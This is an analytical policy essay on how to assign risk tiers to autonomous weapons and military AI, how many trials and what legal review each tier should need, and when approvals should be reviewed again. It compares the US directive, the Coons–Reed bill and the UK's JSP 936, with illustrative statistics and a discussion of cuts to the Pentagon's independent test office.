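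The new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones and another on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. Their headings suggest rules for particular equipment rather than a general system of risk levels. The first reports on the release concentrate on spending, aircraft and the Space Force, and do not appear to show whether negotiators kept, changed or dropped the two levels, the duty of ultimate human responsibility, or the House's coverage of decision-support software. Until the enacted text confirms them, all three are best treated as proposals, and the directive remains the rule that programme offices must follow.

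## Choosing the criteria for risk tiers, with six weapons sorted

If the House provision becomes law, Pentagon officials will have to sort military AI systems into categories using criteria they choose themselves. They have at least seven criteria to consider. Some describe the weapon, while others describe where and how often an army uses it, which nobody knows for certain when development begins.

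### What each criterion catches and misses

Engineers can estimate early how much harm a weapon could do if it failed, mostly from its warhead and range. A finer scale than the Coons–Reed bill's two levels would separate a drone carrying a grenade from a missile that can flatten a building. But this criterion gives an odd result for defensive weapons. The Department of Defense directive counts any inability to perform as intended as a failure, and much of a ship's crew could die if its gun fails to fire. The gun would therefore be in the top tier because of a danger it is there to prevent. Officials should instead base the tier on the harm from wrong attacks and treat missed targets as a separate problem.

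Whether a weapon attacks people or objects is easy to establish, and this criterion identifies the weapons most likely to kill someone who is surrendering. But it doesn't account for people inside objects, since a truck counts as an object whether it carries shells or a family. Officials could fix most of this problem by separating targets with nobody aboard, such as missiles and most drones, from vehicles, boats and buildings.

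The harm a mistake does depends heavily on how many civilians are nearby. That number varies with the place and the day, so a programme office cannot know it in advance. Officials can instead make it a condition of approval, for example by allowing a weapon only where fewer than five civilians live per square kilometre. Commanders would then need recent information, because census maps do not show displaced families.

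A limit on time and area reduces the chance that something changes during a search, but ten minutes over a market is more dangerous than nine hours over an empty ocean. Multiplying the area by the density of civilians helps account for this difference. Twenty square kilometres of desert with one herder per ten square kilometres contain two people, while half a square kilometre of a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre contains 2,000.

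Sorting weapons by whether anyone can stop them identifies munitions that have no link to their crew, but not weapons whose crews have a stop button and too little time or information to use it. Officials could count a weapon as stoppable only if crews have stopped it in exercises.

Neither the directive nor the Coons–Reed bill considers how many weapons the military will deploy. This number largely determines the total harm from small errors, and whether one software fault can affect thousands of weapons at once. It is a poor measure of the risk from a single very powerful weapon. Forecasts of it are also unreliable, because an office that plans for 500 drones may issue 50,000 in a war.

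The last criterion is whether the software keeps changing. A weapon that engineers update every week, or that learns in the field, may no longer behave like the version that passed its tests. But a weapon with fixed software can also become less reliable if the enemy repaints its tanks or starts using civilian trucks. And a rule that penalised every update would discourage engineers from correcting known faults.

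### Expected harm

One formula combines several of these criteria:

expected harm = chance of a wrong engagement × number of engagements × people harmed each time

The table compares two pairs of weapons using invented figures. The software in the last row does not fire, so its engagements are strikes on targets it recommended. Its 1 percent error rate counts only the errors that remain after staff have reviewed its recommendations.

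| Weapon | Chance of a wrong engagement | Engagements a year | People harmed each time | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for people | 10% | 200 | 2 | 40 people |
| Homing drone | 1% | 10,000 | 2 | 200 people |
| Anti-radar munition | 5% | 60 | 4 | 12 people |
| Target-recommendation system | 1% | 2,000 | 5 | 100 people |

The homing drone makes a tenth as many mistakes per attack as the drone that searches for people, but it causes five times as much harm because the army uses it fifty times as often. The recommendation system has a fifth of the munition's error rate but causes about eight times as much harm. The assumption that it is used for 2,000 engagements a year is plausible, given that US forces reportedly struck that many targets in four days with help from the Maven system.

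That does not mean the army should give up its homing drones. They harm one person in every 50 attacks, compared with one in every five for the drone that searches for people. If the army replaced them with less accurate artillery, more people would probably die. An official deciding whether to approve a weapon should mainly compare its harm per attack with that of the alternatives. Total harm is more useful for deciding where to spend reviewers' time. Halving the homing drone's error rate would spare 100 people a year, while halving the searching drone's would spare 20.

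Officials also have to decide whose injuries and deaths count when they assign a weapon to a risk tier. The U.S. Senate bill from Coons and Reed introduces its risk levels as a way to reduce risks to Pentagon personnel and civilians, but its definitions of those levels refer to human life in general. If officials followed the narrower wording, they would not count surrendering enemy soldiers killed by a drone, even though the law of war protects those soldiers.

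The formula is weakest before a weapon exists, because nobody has measured its error rate. Officials could start with the error rate of the most similar weapon in service and lower the figure only when tests justify it. A developer with a better design would then face a stricter early review than the design deserves, but this drawback is probably smaller than that of accepting the developer's own forecast.

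### Rare disasters and failures that happen together

Suppose an army's interceptors attack 60,000 drones a year, and each engagement has a one in three million chance of bringing down an airliner with 200 people aboard. This adds only four deaths a year to the expected harm, but it also means that each year the army has about a one in fifty chance of killing 200 people at once.

Average harm is a poor guide here because no realistic number of tests can distinguish a chance of one in three million from one in 300,000, and at the higher probability the expected harm from airliners would be 40 people a year. The formula also leaves out some consequences. Shooting down a neighbouring country's airliner could start a war or end the alliance that lets the army operate there.

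A separate rule can deal with this by sending a weapon to the top tier if one credible failure could kill more than a set number of people, however unlikely that failure seems. But "credible" is hard to define, because someone with enough imagination can think of a way for almost any weapon to cause a catastrophe. Officials could limit the rule to failures that need no more than two things to go wrong, though some safe weapons would still wait longer for approval.

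Correlated failures are a different problem, because they can turn many small risks into one large one. An army might launch 1,000 identical drones a day, each with a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, there will be about ten wrong attacks a day and rarely more than twenty. But the errors might all come from a flaw in the shared software that makes every drone fail when snow covers the ground. If that happens one day in a hundred, the average is still ten wrong attacks a day, but all 1,000 happen on the snowy day.

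Supervisors who could handle ten mistakes spread over a day could not handle that. They would also have learned to trust the drones after the clean record of the first 99 days. An army can limit the damage by installing new software on a few drones first and capping how many run the same version on one day. Both measures reduce the advantage of numbers that made cheap drones attractive, and keeping two versions of the software means testing both.

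### How Britain, NATO and researchers grade risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, gives each use of AI one of five risk grades, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The grade determines who must approve the project. The policy covers most of the ministry's AI, from object-recognition software to personnel systems, including decision-support tools, which the American directive leaves out.

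| Grade | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation that runs the project, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore go to the investment committee or even to ministers because of its risk. This is good because inexpensive software can influence thousands of strikes.

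JSP 936 singles out AI with "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, for special attention, but a weapon does not automatically get the top grade. Projects go to the ministry's AI policy unit only if the level of risk warrants it. The ministry also declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. So nobody can say in advance which grade the six example weapons would get in Britain.

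The biggest weakness of the British scheme is that the grade depends on residual risk, the risk left if all the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Patriot's residual risk would have looked low until the system shot down the Tornado, because its developers counted on operators to catch the software's mistakes.

A reasonable argument for using residual risk is that it rewards safeguards. A developer who adds a reliable limit on where a drone can fly gets a lower grade and a quicker approval. The ministry could keep that incentive by counting a safeguard, including a human one, only after testers have shown that it works.

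Britain has so far published more about the structure of its scheme than about its results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) says the ministry's use of responsible-AI rules is at a "formative stage". Project owners manage most risks locally and pass the more significant ones upwards, so a project may get senior attention only if its owner thinks it needs some. A 2026 handbook for developers gives routes for passing risks upwards, but Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, noted that the handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still in development.

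A training tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, refers readers to the ministry's general risk-management rules for the calculation. It lists only four grades, omitting "severe", so teams that rely on it may use a different scale from the officials who approve their projects.

NATO has six principles for military AI, including lawfulness and reliability, but does not appear to have risk grades. It set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practical tools. Under the board's founding terms, the leaders of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess themselves against the principles, and projects must meet a certification standard once the board issues one. Member countries can choose whether to use these tools. Each government, not the board, decides whether to approve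 its own weapons.

The board has a broader membership than the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons. Its members also come from universities, companies and civil society, according to NATO's *Innovation and technology* page, updated on November 30, 2026.

The lack of common grades could matter if allies start accepting one another's approvals. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* reports that Matthew Johnson, who then led the Pentagon's responsible-AI work, said in 2024 that one country might not need to repeat another's certification if their processes matched. Johnson's team had written a version of its checklist with NATO, but that version is not public. Sharing approvals would save time but also spread mistakes, because a weapon that one country put in too low a tier could enter another's forces without a fresh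 check.

Researchers have mostly asked governments for more systematic grading. In April 2024, seven months before Britain published JSP 936, Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) proposed a risk framework for AI-enabled military systems. It called the American directive the only document of its kind that any national military had released, and indispensable despite complaints that it was too weak or too slow. SIPRI's survey of practices (2025) made detailed risk assessment one of its eight themes. No official has the job of approving weapons under proposals like these unless a ministry adopts them.

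### The six weapons under three schemes

The last column of the table below uses an illustrative scheme with three tiers. A weapon goes in the top tier if any one of these is true:

- It selects people as targets.
- One fault could kill 100 or more people before anyone is likely to stop it.
- It can search inhabited land for more than ten minutes with nobody able to call it off.
- Its software goes on learning in the field after the tests are over.

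A weapon goes in the bottom tier only if a person picks each target, its expected harm is below ten people a year, and none of the conditions above is true. Everything else goes in the middle tier. The service that wants the weapon would approve those in the bottom tier, a Pentagon official outside that service would approve those in the middle, and the directive's senior officials would approve those in the top. The thresholds are arbitrary, and a legislature would have to choose its own.

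| Weapon | Current US directive | Coons–Reed bill | Illustrative scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun | Exempt from senior review | Exempt | Middle |
| Anti-radar munition | Two senior reviews | Level 2, plus a special finding because nobody can watch it | Middle over empty desert, top over inhabited land |
| Homing drone | Exempt from senior review | No weapon level, but its software might be Level 2 | Bottom for a few hundred attacks a year, middle for thousands |
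| Drone that searches for people | Two senior reviews | Level 2, plus the special finding if nobody watches it | Top |
| Interceptors | Exempt for a base or a crewed ship, but two senior reviews to protect infantry on foot | Exempt against urgent or mass attacks | Middle, or top near a working airport |
| Target-recommendation system | Not covered | Exempt on a literal reading, otherwise Level 2 | Top |

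Both American schemes exempt the ship's gun as a supervised defensive weapon, but the illustrative scheme puts it in the middle tier because no person picks its targets. The extra signature would probably add little for a gun with such a long service record. The same rule would be more useful for a system like Patriot, which would go in the top tier wherever airliners fly within its range.

The directive and the bill treat the anti-radar munition and the drone that searches for people almost identically. Both weapons select their own targets and can kill. The illustrative scheme separates them when the munition flies over empty desert, because a mistake there is unlikely to hit anyone and a radar cannot surrender. The scheme sends both weapons to the same officials when the munition flies over farmland, because nobody can call it back if civilians arrive.

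The schemes classify the homing drone differently because they use different criteria. Under the directive, it is enough that an operator picks each target. The bill's two weapon levels apply only to autonomous weapons, so neither covers the drone. But its tracking software may count as an "artificial intelligence capability", which the bill grades separately. If the tracker fails, the drone misses, which arguably puts the software in Level 2. In the illustrative scheme, the tier also depends on the number of attacks. At the error rate in the earlier table, 400 attacks a year would harm eight people and 10,000 would harm 200, so a large purchase would need approval from outside the service.

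The directive sorts the interceptors by what they protect, while the bill sorts them only by the kind of attack they stop. A platoon on foot needs protection from drones as much as a base does, so the bill's approach makes more sense on this point. Only the illustrative scheme takes into account what else is in the sky, and it would treat the same interceptors more strictly beside an airport than on a remote stretch of front.

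The widest disagreement is over the recommendation system, which the American directive leaves out and the illustrative scheme puts in the top tier. The directive excludes it on the grounds that people decide which recommendations to accept. Yet people approved the strike on the school in Minab, reportedly based on one outdated record. Even if AI played no part in that strike, software that draws on the same records could repeat such an error many times a day.

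The software gets more review than a munition that explodes, even though it is easier to correct and a commander can check its output before anyone fires. Those are good reasons to let officials approve it quickly once staff have shown in exercises that they catch its errors. The review is still needed because the commander's check is the step most likely to fail when the pace picks up.

### How weapons end up in the wrong tier

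A developer who wants quick approval has a reason to describe a weapon so that it falls in a low tier. If the middle tier starts at ten people a year, the developer can forecast nine. The developer can also split a weapon into parts. Suppose one program picks out vehicles and sends their coordinates to a drone, which attacks any coordinates it receives. The developer could present the program as decision support and the drone as a simple guided munition. But together the program and drone select and attack targets without a person, so they are an autonomous weapon.

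Officials can prevent this by classifying the assembled system by what it can do, whatever the developer calls each part. The developer should also have to justify the proposed tier in writing, with evidence, as the UK Ministry of Defence already expects for claims about safety. The drawback is that some weapons would get a strict review because of a function their crews never intend to use. A developer could avoid that by removing the function, which would also make the weapon safer.

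Someone outside the service should also check a sample of the decisions. If a service puts 200 weapons in the bottom tier and ten of them belong higher, an auditor who picks 20 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one, but on average will find only one of the ten. The audit will do little to deter misclassification unless each discovery has consequences, such as a fresh review of everything the same office has classified that year. Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on weapons close to a boundary between tiers. Few people have both the security clearances and the engineering knowledge that auditors need.

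A broad middle tier hides differences between weapons even when everyone is honest. Under the illustrative scheme, a weapon expected to harm 11 people a year and one expected to harm 1,000 could both fall in the middle tier. Britain has five grades of risk but only three approval routes, so a severe risk goes to the same official as a critical one. Adding tiers would separate such cases, but it would also give developers and reviewers more boundaries to argue about.

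A remedy that takes less work is to record the answer for every criterion next to the tier. A reviewer who sees that a weapon is in the middle tier only because the army plans to buy 50,000 can concentrate on the software that all of them share. For another weapon in the same tier, the concern may be that its crew has four seconds to stop it. Recording the answers adds a page of paperwork, and it works only if reviewers are free to ask for different evidence about two weapons in the same tier.

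The most dangerous error may come after a weapon has been assigned to the correct tier, when an army moves it. Interceptors that have defended a desert base for a year could go to a base beside a city, where debris would fall on apartment blocks and airliners pass overhead. The American directive limits the use of exempt weapons outside their exempt role, but that limit would not cover this move, because the role is base defense in both places. The British rules are better in this case because the UK Ministry of Defence must reassess how people control a system when its context of use changes.

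An approval could instead name the setting as well as the weapon. It might allow the interceptors only where no airliner flies within 20 kilometres, and limit how many interceptors may be in the air at once. Engineers could build some of these limits into the software, so that the weapon will not launch outside the approved area. A commander whose base is attacked in a new place would then be unable to launch the interceptors, which is a reasonable objection to such limits. Developers could reduce that risk by seeking approval for several settings at the start, including crowded ones, but they would have to pay for realistic tests in each.

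## How much testing and legal review each tier should require

A risk tier changes little unless the weapons in it must pass tests or legal review. Testing also matters more as the human role shrinks. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a weapon, from indirect control, meaning the trust people can place in its performance. Once a crew has launched a munition it cannot recall, only indirect control remains, and that trust is justified only as far as test results support it.

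### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974. Government lawyers conduct the reviews, often from within the same service that wants the weapon. Some countries also include engineers and doctors on the review team.

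The lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge the weapon in its normal, expected use, since soldiers could misuse any weapon. Approval often comes with conditions, such as a ban on use in towns.

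The treaty has more than 170 parties, but researchers have found only about twenty that conduct such reviews. The treaty doesn't set a procedure or require governments to publish anything, so some may conduct reviews in secret. Many others buy their weapons abroad and rely on the seller's review. That is a poor substitute, because the seller may have signed different treaties and reviewed the weapon for use in different conditions. A small defence ministry may also have nobody who can interpret the test data.

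A lawyer can review a rifle from its drawings and some tests of its ammunition. Whether a weapon that searches for targets is lawful depends on how its software responds to particular objects in particular places. A program trained on pictures of tanks in dry grassland may identify them poorly in a snowy suburb, even if nobody has altered the weapon. The lawyer therefore depends on the testers, and should tell them before development which test results the final review will require.

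The law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, so a reviewer has to judge whether a commander who knows the weapon's error rate could still obey the rules on distinction and proportionality. An approval that reads "lawful if civilians are absent" mostly leaves the problem to the commander. A more useful approval would list the settings in which testers have tried the weapon, with the error rate in each, and leave every other setting unapproved.

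Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends targets. Such software is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, though it may be part of a "means or method of warfare". A government can review the software without settling this question.

### What each kind of test can show

Software checks come first because they are cheap. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program will never arm the warhead outside a programmed boundary, provided the position data are right. But they cannot prove that it recognises tanks, because nobody can write an exact definition of how a tank looks, so they measure how often it is right on labelled pictures that were not used to train it. The score can mislead if the pictures are too alike. For example, ten thousand frames from twenty flights are closer, as evidence, to twenty independent pictures than to ten thousand.

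A simulation can run a million searches overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a crowd running between the weapon and its target. It is good for finding failures but much less reliable for measuring how often they happen, because it includes only what its programmers thought to put in. Testers can check a simulation by comparing its predictions with the results of a field trial. If it predicts two errors and the weapon makes nine, they have little reason to trust its other predictions.

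Field trials add real sensors, dust, vibration and crews. Most don't need an explosion, because testers can fit an inert warhead, or carry the weapon's seeker on a crewed aircraft and record what it would have attacked. They can also hire people to play farmers or surrendering soldiers, but actors who know that nobody will shoot them don't move the way frightened people do.

The last step is a trial against people who try to deceive the weapon. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a robot that engineers had spent days training to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, presumably because its software had learned to recognize only Marines who were walking.

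Those Marines were trying not to look like targets. It would be more dangerous if an enemy made civilians look like targets, for example by running a military radar beside a hospital, so testers should try that too. These trials reveal weaknesses but don't measure a failure rate, because the testers deliberately pick the hardest cases. A real enemy will also think of tricks the testers missed.

Armies publish few results for autonomous target recognition, and detailed ones from 2025 or later seem especially rare. The older Maven figures, which show accuracy on tanks halving in snow, are still unusual in separating results by weather. In autumn 2025 the Financial Times reported that a German company's loitering munition had missed in all four attempts during British and German army trials. Even a weapon that hits half the time would miss all four attempts in about one trial series out of sixteen.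 The misses also reveal little about recognition, since a munition can miss for many other reasons.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction p of trials, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a weapon with failure rate p would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

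(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − p) is negative. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the answer is roughly 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

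A single failure raises the number of trials required by nearly 60 percent. The figures in the last column come from adding the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)^(n−1), to the chance of none.

Testers have to choose between the two plans before they start. Suppose they aim for 299 trials without a failure, see one failure, and then decide to extend the test to 473. A weapon that fails once in 100 trials would pass this combined plan about 7.6 percent of the time, rather than 5 percent. If engineers repair the fault instead, the earlier trials tested different software, and strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero.

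The test can also reject weapons that meet the limit. A weapon that fails an average of once in 200 trials has half the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 100 allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Developers who know this will either make their weapons much more reliable than the limit requires or ask for a longer test plan that allows a few failures.

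A weapon's error rate depends on whether each object it meets or each attack it makes counts as a trial. Suppose a weapon attacks nine out of ten tanks it meets and one in 1,000 harmless vehicles. On a road with 100 harmless vehicles for every tank, it will meet 1,000 harmless vehicles for every ten tanks. It will make nine correct attacks and one wrong one, so 10 percent of its attacks will be wrong. The Patriot figures from 2003 had the same pattern. A test report should therefore give the error rate per harmless object and the amount of traffic the weapon will face.

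### When trials differ from the battlefield

The calculation holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and more trials in the same conditions won't reveal failures that occur only in others. Suppose a weapon passes 2,995 trials in clear air, but one real mission in fifty takes place in thick smoke, where it picks the wrong target half the time. Its failure rate on real missions is then at least 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit it seemed to meet.

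Testers can divide the trials among the conditions they expect, but the number of trials needed grows quickly. Three kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night make eighteen combinations. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 in each combination takes 18 × 299 = 5,382 trials.

Repeated trials can also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. If testers fly past 30 trucks ten times each, the ten results for each truck will resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of passes per truck and r measures how similar the results are, from 0 to 1. With ten passes per truck and r at 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 300 passes provide about as much evidence as 55 independent trials. They can rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 19, but not 1 in 100.

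An army can get more realistic evidence by running the software on real missions without letting it fire. A person picks the targets, and the software records what it would have attacked. This uses no extra munitions and exposes the software to weather and deception that no test range has. But it covers only the places where operators chose to look, and someone still has to find out what each object was.

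### What a low and a high tier could demand

The bottom tier of the illustrative scheme contains weapons such as a homing drone that an army uses a few hundred times a year. The top tier includes munitions that search inhabited land and cannot be recalled. The table gives one possible set of requirements for each tier, and its prices are assumed round figures.

| Demand | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
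| Failure rate to rule out | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 overall and 1 in 100 in each setting |
| Failure-free trials without a live warhead | 299 | 2,995, spread evenly over ten settings |
| Time at 20 trials a day | 15 days | 150 days |
| Live shots, all without a fault | 29 | 59 |
| Price of one munition | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the live shots | $29,000 | $5.9 million |
| Cost if every trial without a live warhead used up a munition | $299,000 | About $300 million |
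| Trial against deceivers | A week, with the service's own team | A month, with an outside team free to choose its tricks |
| Legal review | One lawyer | Lawyers and engineers from outside the service, who approve each setting by name |

If each error harms two people, as the earlier estimate assumed, a drone that meets the low-tier limit and is used 400 times a year stays in the tier. An army that wanted to use the drone 10,000 times a year and harm fewer than ten people a year would have to show an error rate below one in 2,000, which takes 5,990 trials without an error. Three working weeks and a few hundred thousand dollars is not much to ask before issuing a weapon that thousands of soldiers may use.

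The 2,995 trials in the high tier can be split evenly across ten settings, with at least 299 in each. The live shots test the fuze, the warhead and the final approach. After 59 shots without a failure, testers can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20, a much weaker limit than the one for choosing targets. That seems acceptable if a failed fuze usually means a dud, but not if it means an explosion over the wrong house. For middle-tier weapons, it would be reasonable to require 299 trials in each setting where the service wants to use them.

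A general will object that 150 days is too long in a war. Using three test ranges would cut that to 50 days, but it would be better to approve the weapon in stages. After 299 trials over open desert, commanders could use it there while testers move on to farmland. The danger is that someone in a hurry will define "open desert" to include the villages along its edge.

For the drone that searches for people, the trials would need actors who surrender, lie wounded, carry tools or pick up a rifle to hand it in. Munitions would cost little because nobody would fire at the actors. But no test range can reproduce a terrified soldier surrendering at dawn. A clean record would still be evidence, but weaker evidence than the same record for a weapon that searches for radars.

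Testing target-recommendation software requires no munitions. Testers can run it on old cases and check its answers, but they first have to establish the correct answer for each case. If an analyst needs half an hour and a recent image for each case, 2,995 cases take one person about 37 weeks or ten people about a month. The analysts must not rely on the database that the software uses, or they will repeat the database's mistakes. Testers should also measure how many of the software's errors the staff catch, since the tier depends on the errors left after human review.

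No trial programme can be long enough to measure the risk of the rarest disasters. Showing that an interceptor brings down an airliner in fewer than one in three million engagements would take about nine million clean trials, or more than 1,200 years at 20 a day. Engineers can add separate safeguards, such as a rule against firing near air routes and a check for an airliner's transponder signal. If each fails less than once in 1,000 engagements, both together should fail less than once in a million, and about 6,000 trials could support that figure, rather than the three million needed to test it directly.

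The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. A power failure on the airliner could disable its transponder and also force it off its route. Both safeguards would then fail, and the true risk could be far higher than one in a million.

### A fixed error rate or the human record

A fixed limit on a weapon's error rate is easy to state and check, and it doesn't loosen when soldiers are tired or badly trained. But any number is partly arbitrary, and a strict one could rule out a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than the soldiers it would replace. If soldiers attack the wrong vehicle once in 50 times, more people will die if a weapon that does so once in 90 times is rejected.

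A rule that the weapon must do no worse than people, as in Slotkin's waiver, avoids that outcome, but nobody knows how often people are wrong. Friendly fire caused roughly a quarter of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, but that is a share of deaths rather than of attacks. In 2017 Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in The New York Times Magazine that about one in five coalition air strikes they examined in northern Iraq had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their figure does not measure mistaken identity either, because an attack on the right target can also kill civilians.

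Hardly any weapon could pass under the official rate in that case, but a quite dangerous one might under the reporters' rate. A service that controls the records could choose whichever figure suited it.

Instead of relying on the records, testers can put people and the weapon through the same trials, but this takes many trials. Suppose the true error rate is 2 percent for people and 1 percent for the weapon. Testers would need about 1,800 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at 95 percent confidence, that the weapon is better. People may also be more careful on a test range than in combat, which would make the weapon look worse than it is.

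The Coons–Reed bill's exception for unsupervised weapons instead compares them with supervised weapons that have passed the same review. This comparison is easier to carry out because testers can put both weapons through identical trials, but both could still be bad.

The best rule is probably a fixed limit for every tier, plus a comparison with human performance for the top tier. The limit protects civilians when the human standard is low. The comparison prevents an army from replacing careful crews with a weapon that meets the limit but does worse than the crews did. Below the top tier, the comparison would usually not be worth making.

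### The testing rules in the Senate text

The U.S. Senate bill from Coons and Reed would require the director of operational test and evaluation, head of the Pentagon's independent test office, to ensure that each covered system works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Testers would have to look for unexpected behaviour, attack the software as hackers might, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it. They would use simulation "whenever feasible". The bill specifies no error rate or minimum number of trials.

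The bill also requires testing to identify new operating states, such as an added automatic mode, and lets the director decide how much extra testing each one needs. This is sensible given the Patriot shootdown in which an officer lost track of the mode. A working group would issue safety standards for autonomy. Numbers like those above would fit well in these standards, because experts can revise a standard more easily than Congress can revise a law.

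The Senate Armed Services Committee put similar testing duties into its defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association, and added a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would be far more useful if it also recorded how often soldiers used each weapon, because the number of failures alone doesn't show how reliable a weapon is. If it covered weapons that people aim, it could also begin to provide the missing human error rates.

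A July 14 vote to open Senate debate on the committee's bill failed 50 to 46 because it needed 60 votes (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

Last year's defence act takes a similar approach to AI models by requiring a Pentagon team to set levels of assessment according to the risk of each use (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028. Congress set no performance thresholds. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year, and Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer. For example, a recommendation system used by a small targeting cell might not count as major, though one used across a whole command probably would.

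### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

Congress created the test office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, so that someone independent of the services would judge their tests. Hegseth's May 2025 order to cut the office, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that redundant and non-essential work was slowing the delivery of weapons and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The order reduced the office's budget by almost 80 percent, according to an August letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

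Figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for Congress, add up to 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The congressional letter gives a starting figure of 126. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. On GAO's figures, there are now about four programmes per position, up from three.

That understates the loss, because the order also ended the office's contractor support. The contractor managed the raw test data, and staff lost access to the central collection for about two months. According to the letter, some staff also took on programmes in fields they did not know. GAO concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not name a defective weapon that had already reached them.

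The two-thirds cut in the Pentagon's latest budget request is separate from the 2025 cut, and the Arms Control Association gives no dollar figure for the newer cut. The two percentages may start from different budgets, so multiplying them may not give the combined cut. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and the members of Congress argue that the Pentagon is not complying.

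The case for a smaller office is that the services have their own testers and a second review takes time. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former officials said the cut could speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. By May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the reorganisation. It has also taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether testing has got worse.

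Fast-track programmes are the largest gap in the oversight of autonomous weapons testing. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's main route for rapid prototyping and fielding, and GAO reported concerns that the services might use such routes to avoid operational tests. The Coons–Reed bill would close this gap in law, because the director's duty would apply to weapons on any route, including those not on the oversight list.

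The Senate committee's bill would also allow a new command for autonomous systems with special testing authorities and some power to buy weapons, DefenseScoop reported. That could shorten the wait for test ranges, but the commander who wants a weapon would then have influence over its tests. The independent office would be the obvious check on that commander, but with 45 civilian positions, it could read the command's test reports and seldom send anyone to watch the trials.

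## When an approved weapon must be reviewed again

Officials approve a weapon on the evidence they have at the time. In spring 2024 Russian crews in Ukraine began building sheet-metal shells over their tanks to protect them from drones, which made the tanks look like sheds. A drone that had passed its tests that January would probably have missed many of these tanks. If its engineers had then added pictures of the covered tanks to its training data, it might have started mistaking real sheds for tanks and attacking them.

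Retraining a recognition model to identify one new vehicle can change how it classifies others, because it doesn't store a separate rule for each object. Ordinary software changes cause fewer unexpected side effects of this kind, but even a security patch can delay the stop command or change what the crew sees on the screen.

An approval can also go out of date when the weapon itself has not changed. The enemy may learn to fool it, or commanders may use it in a place where it was never tested or against a target the lawyers never considered. Three years after a gun's trials, the sailors who learned its weaknesses may also have left the ship.

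### Expiry dates, defined changes and incidents

The simplest rule is an expiry date, which makes officials review the weapon again even if nobody has noticed a problem. It doesn't trigger a review when a fault appears in the first month, and it makes reviewers spend time on weapons that have hardly changed. If the date falls during a war, they will be under pressure to renew the approval without looking closely.

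A rule can instead require a new review after particular changes, such as a new kind of target, a new firing mode or a retrained model. This covers most changes an army makes to its own weapon, but not changes in what the enemy does. Small changes can also add up. If each update raises the error rate by 2 percent of its previous value, no practical test will detect the difference between consecutive versions, but after 78 updates the error rate will be about 4.7 times the original (1.02^78). Testers can guard against this by comparing each version with the one that officials approved rather than the previous one.

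An incident is a persuasive reason for a new review because it comes from real use. But often nobody notices an incident when a munition explodes out of radio contact. If a new review requires an incident, and near misses don't count, it may not happen until someone has died.

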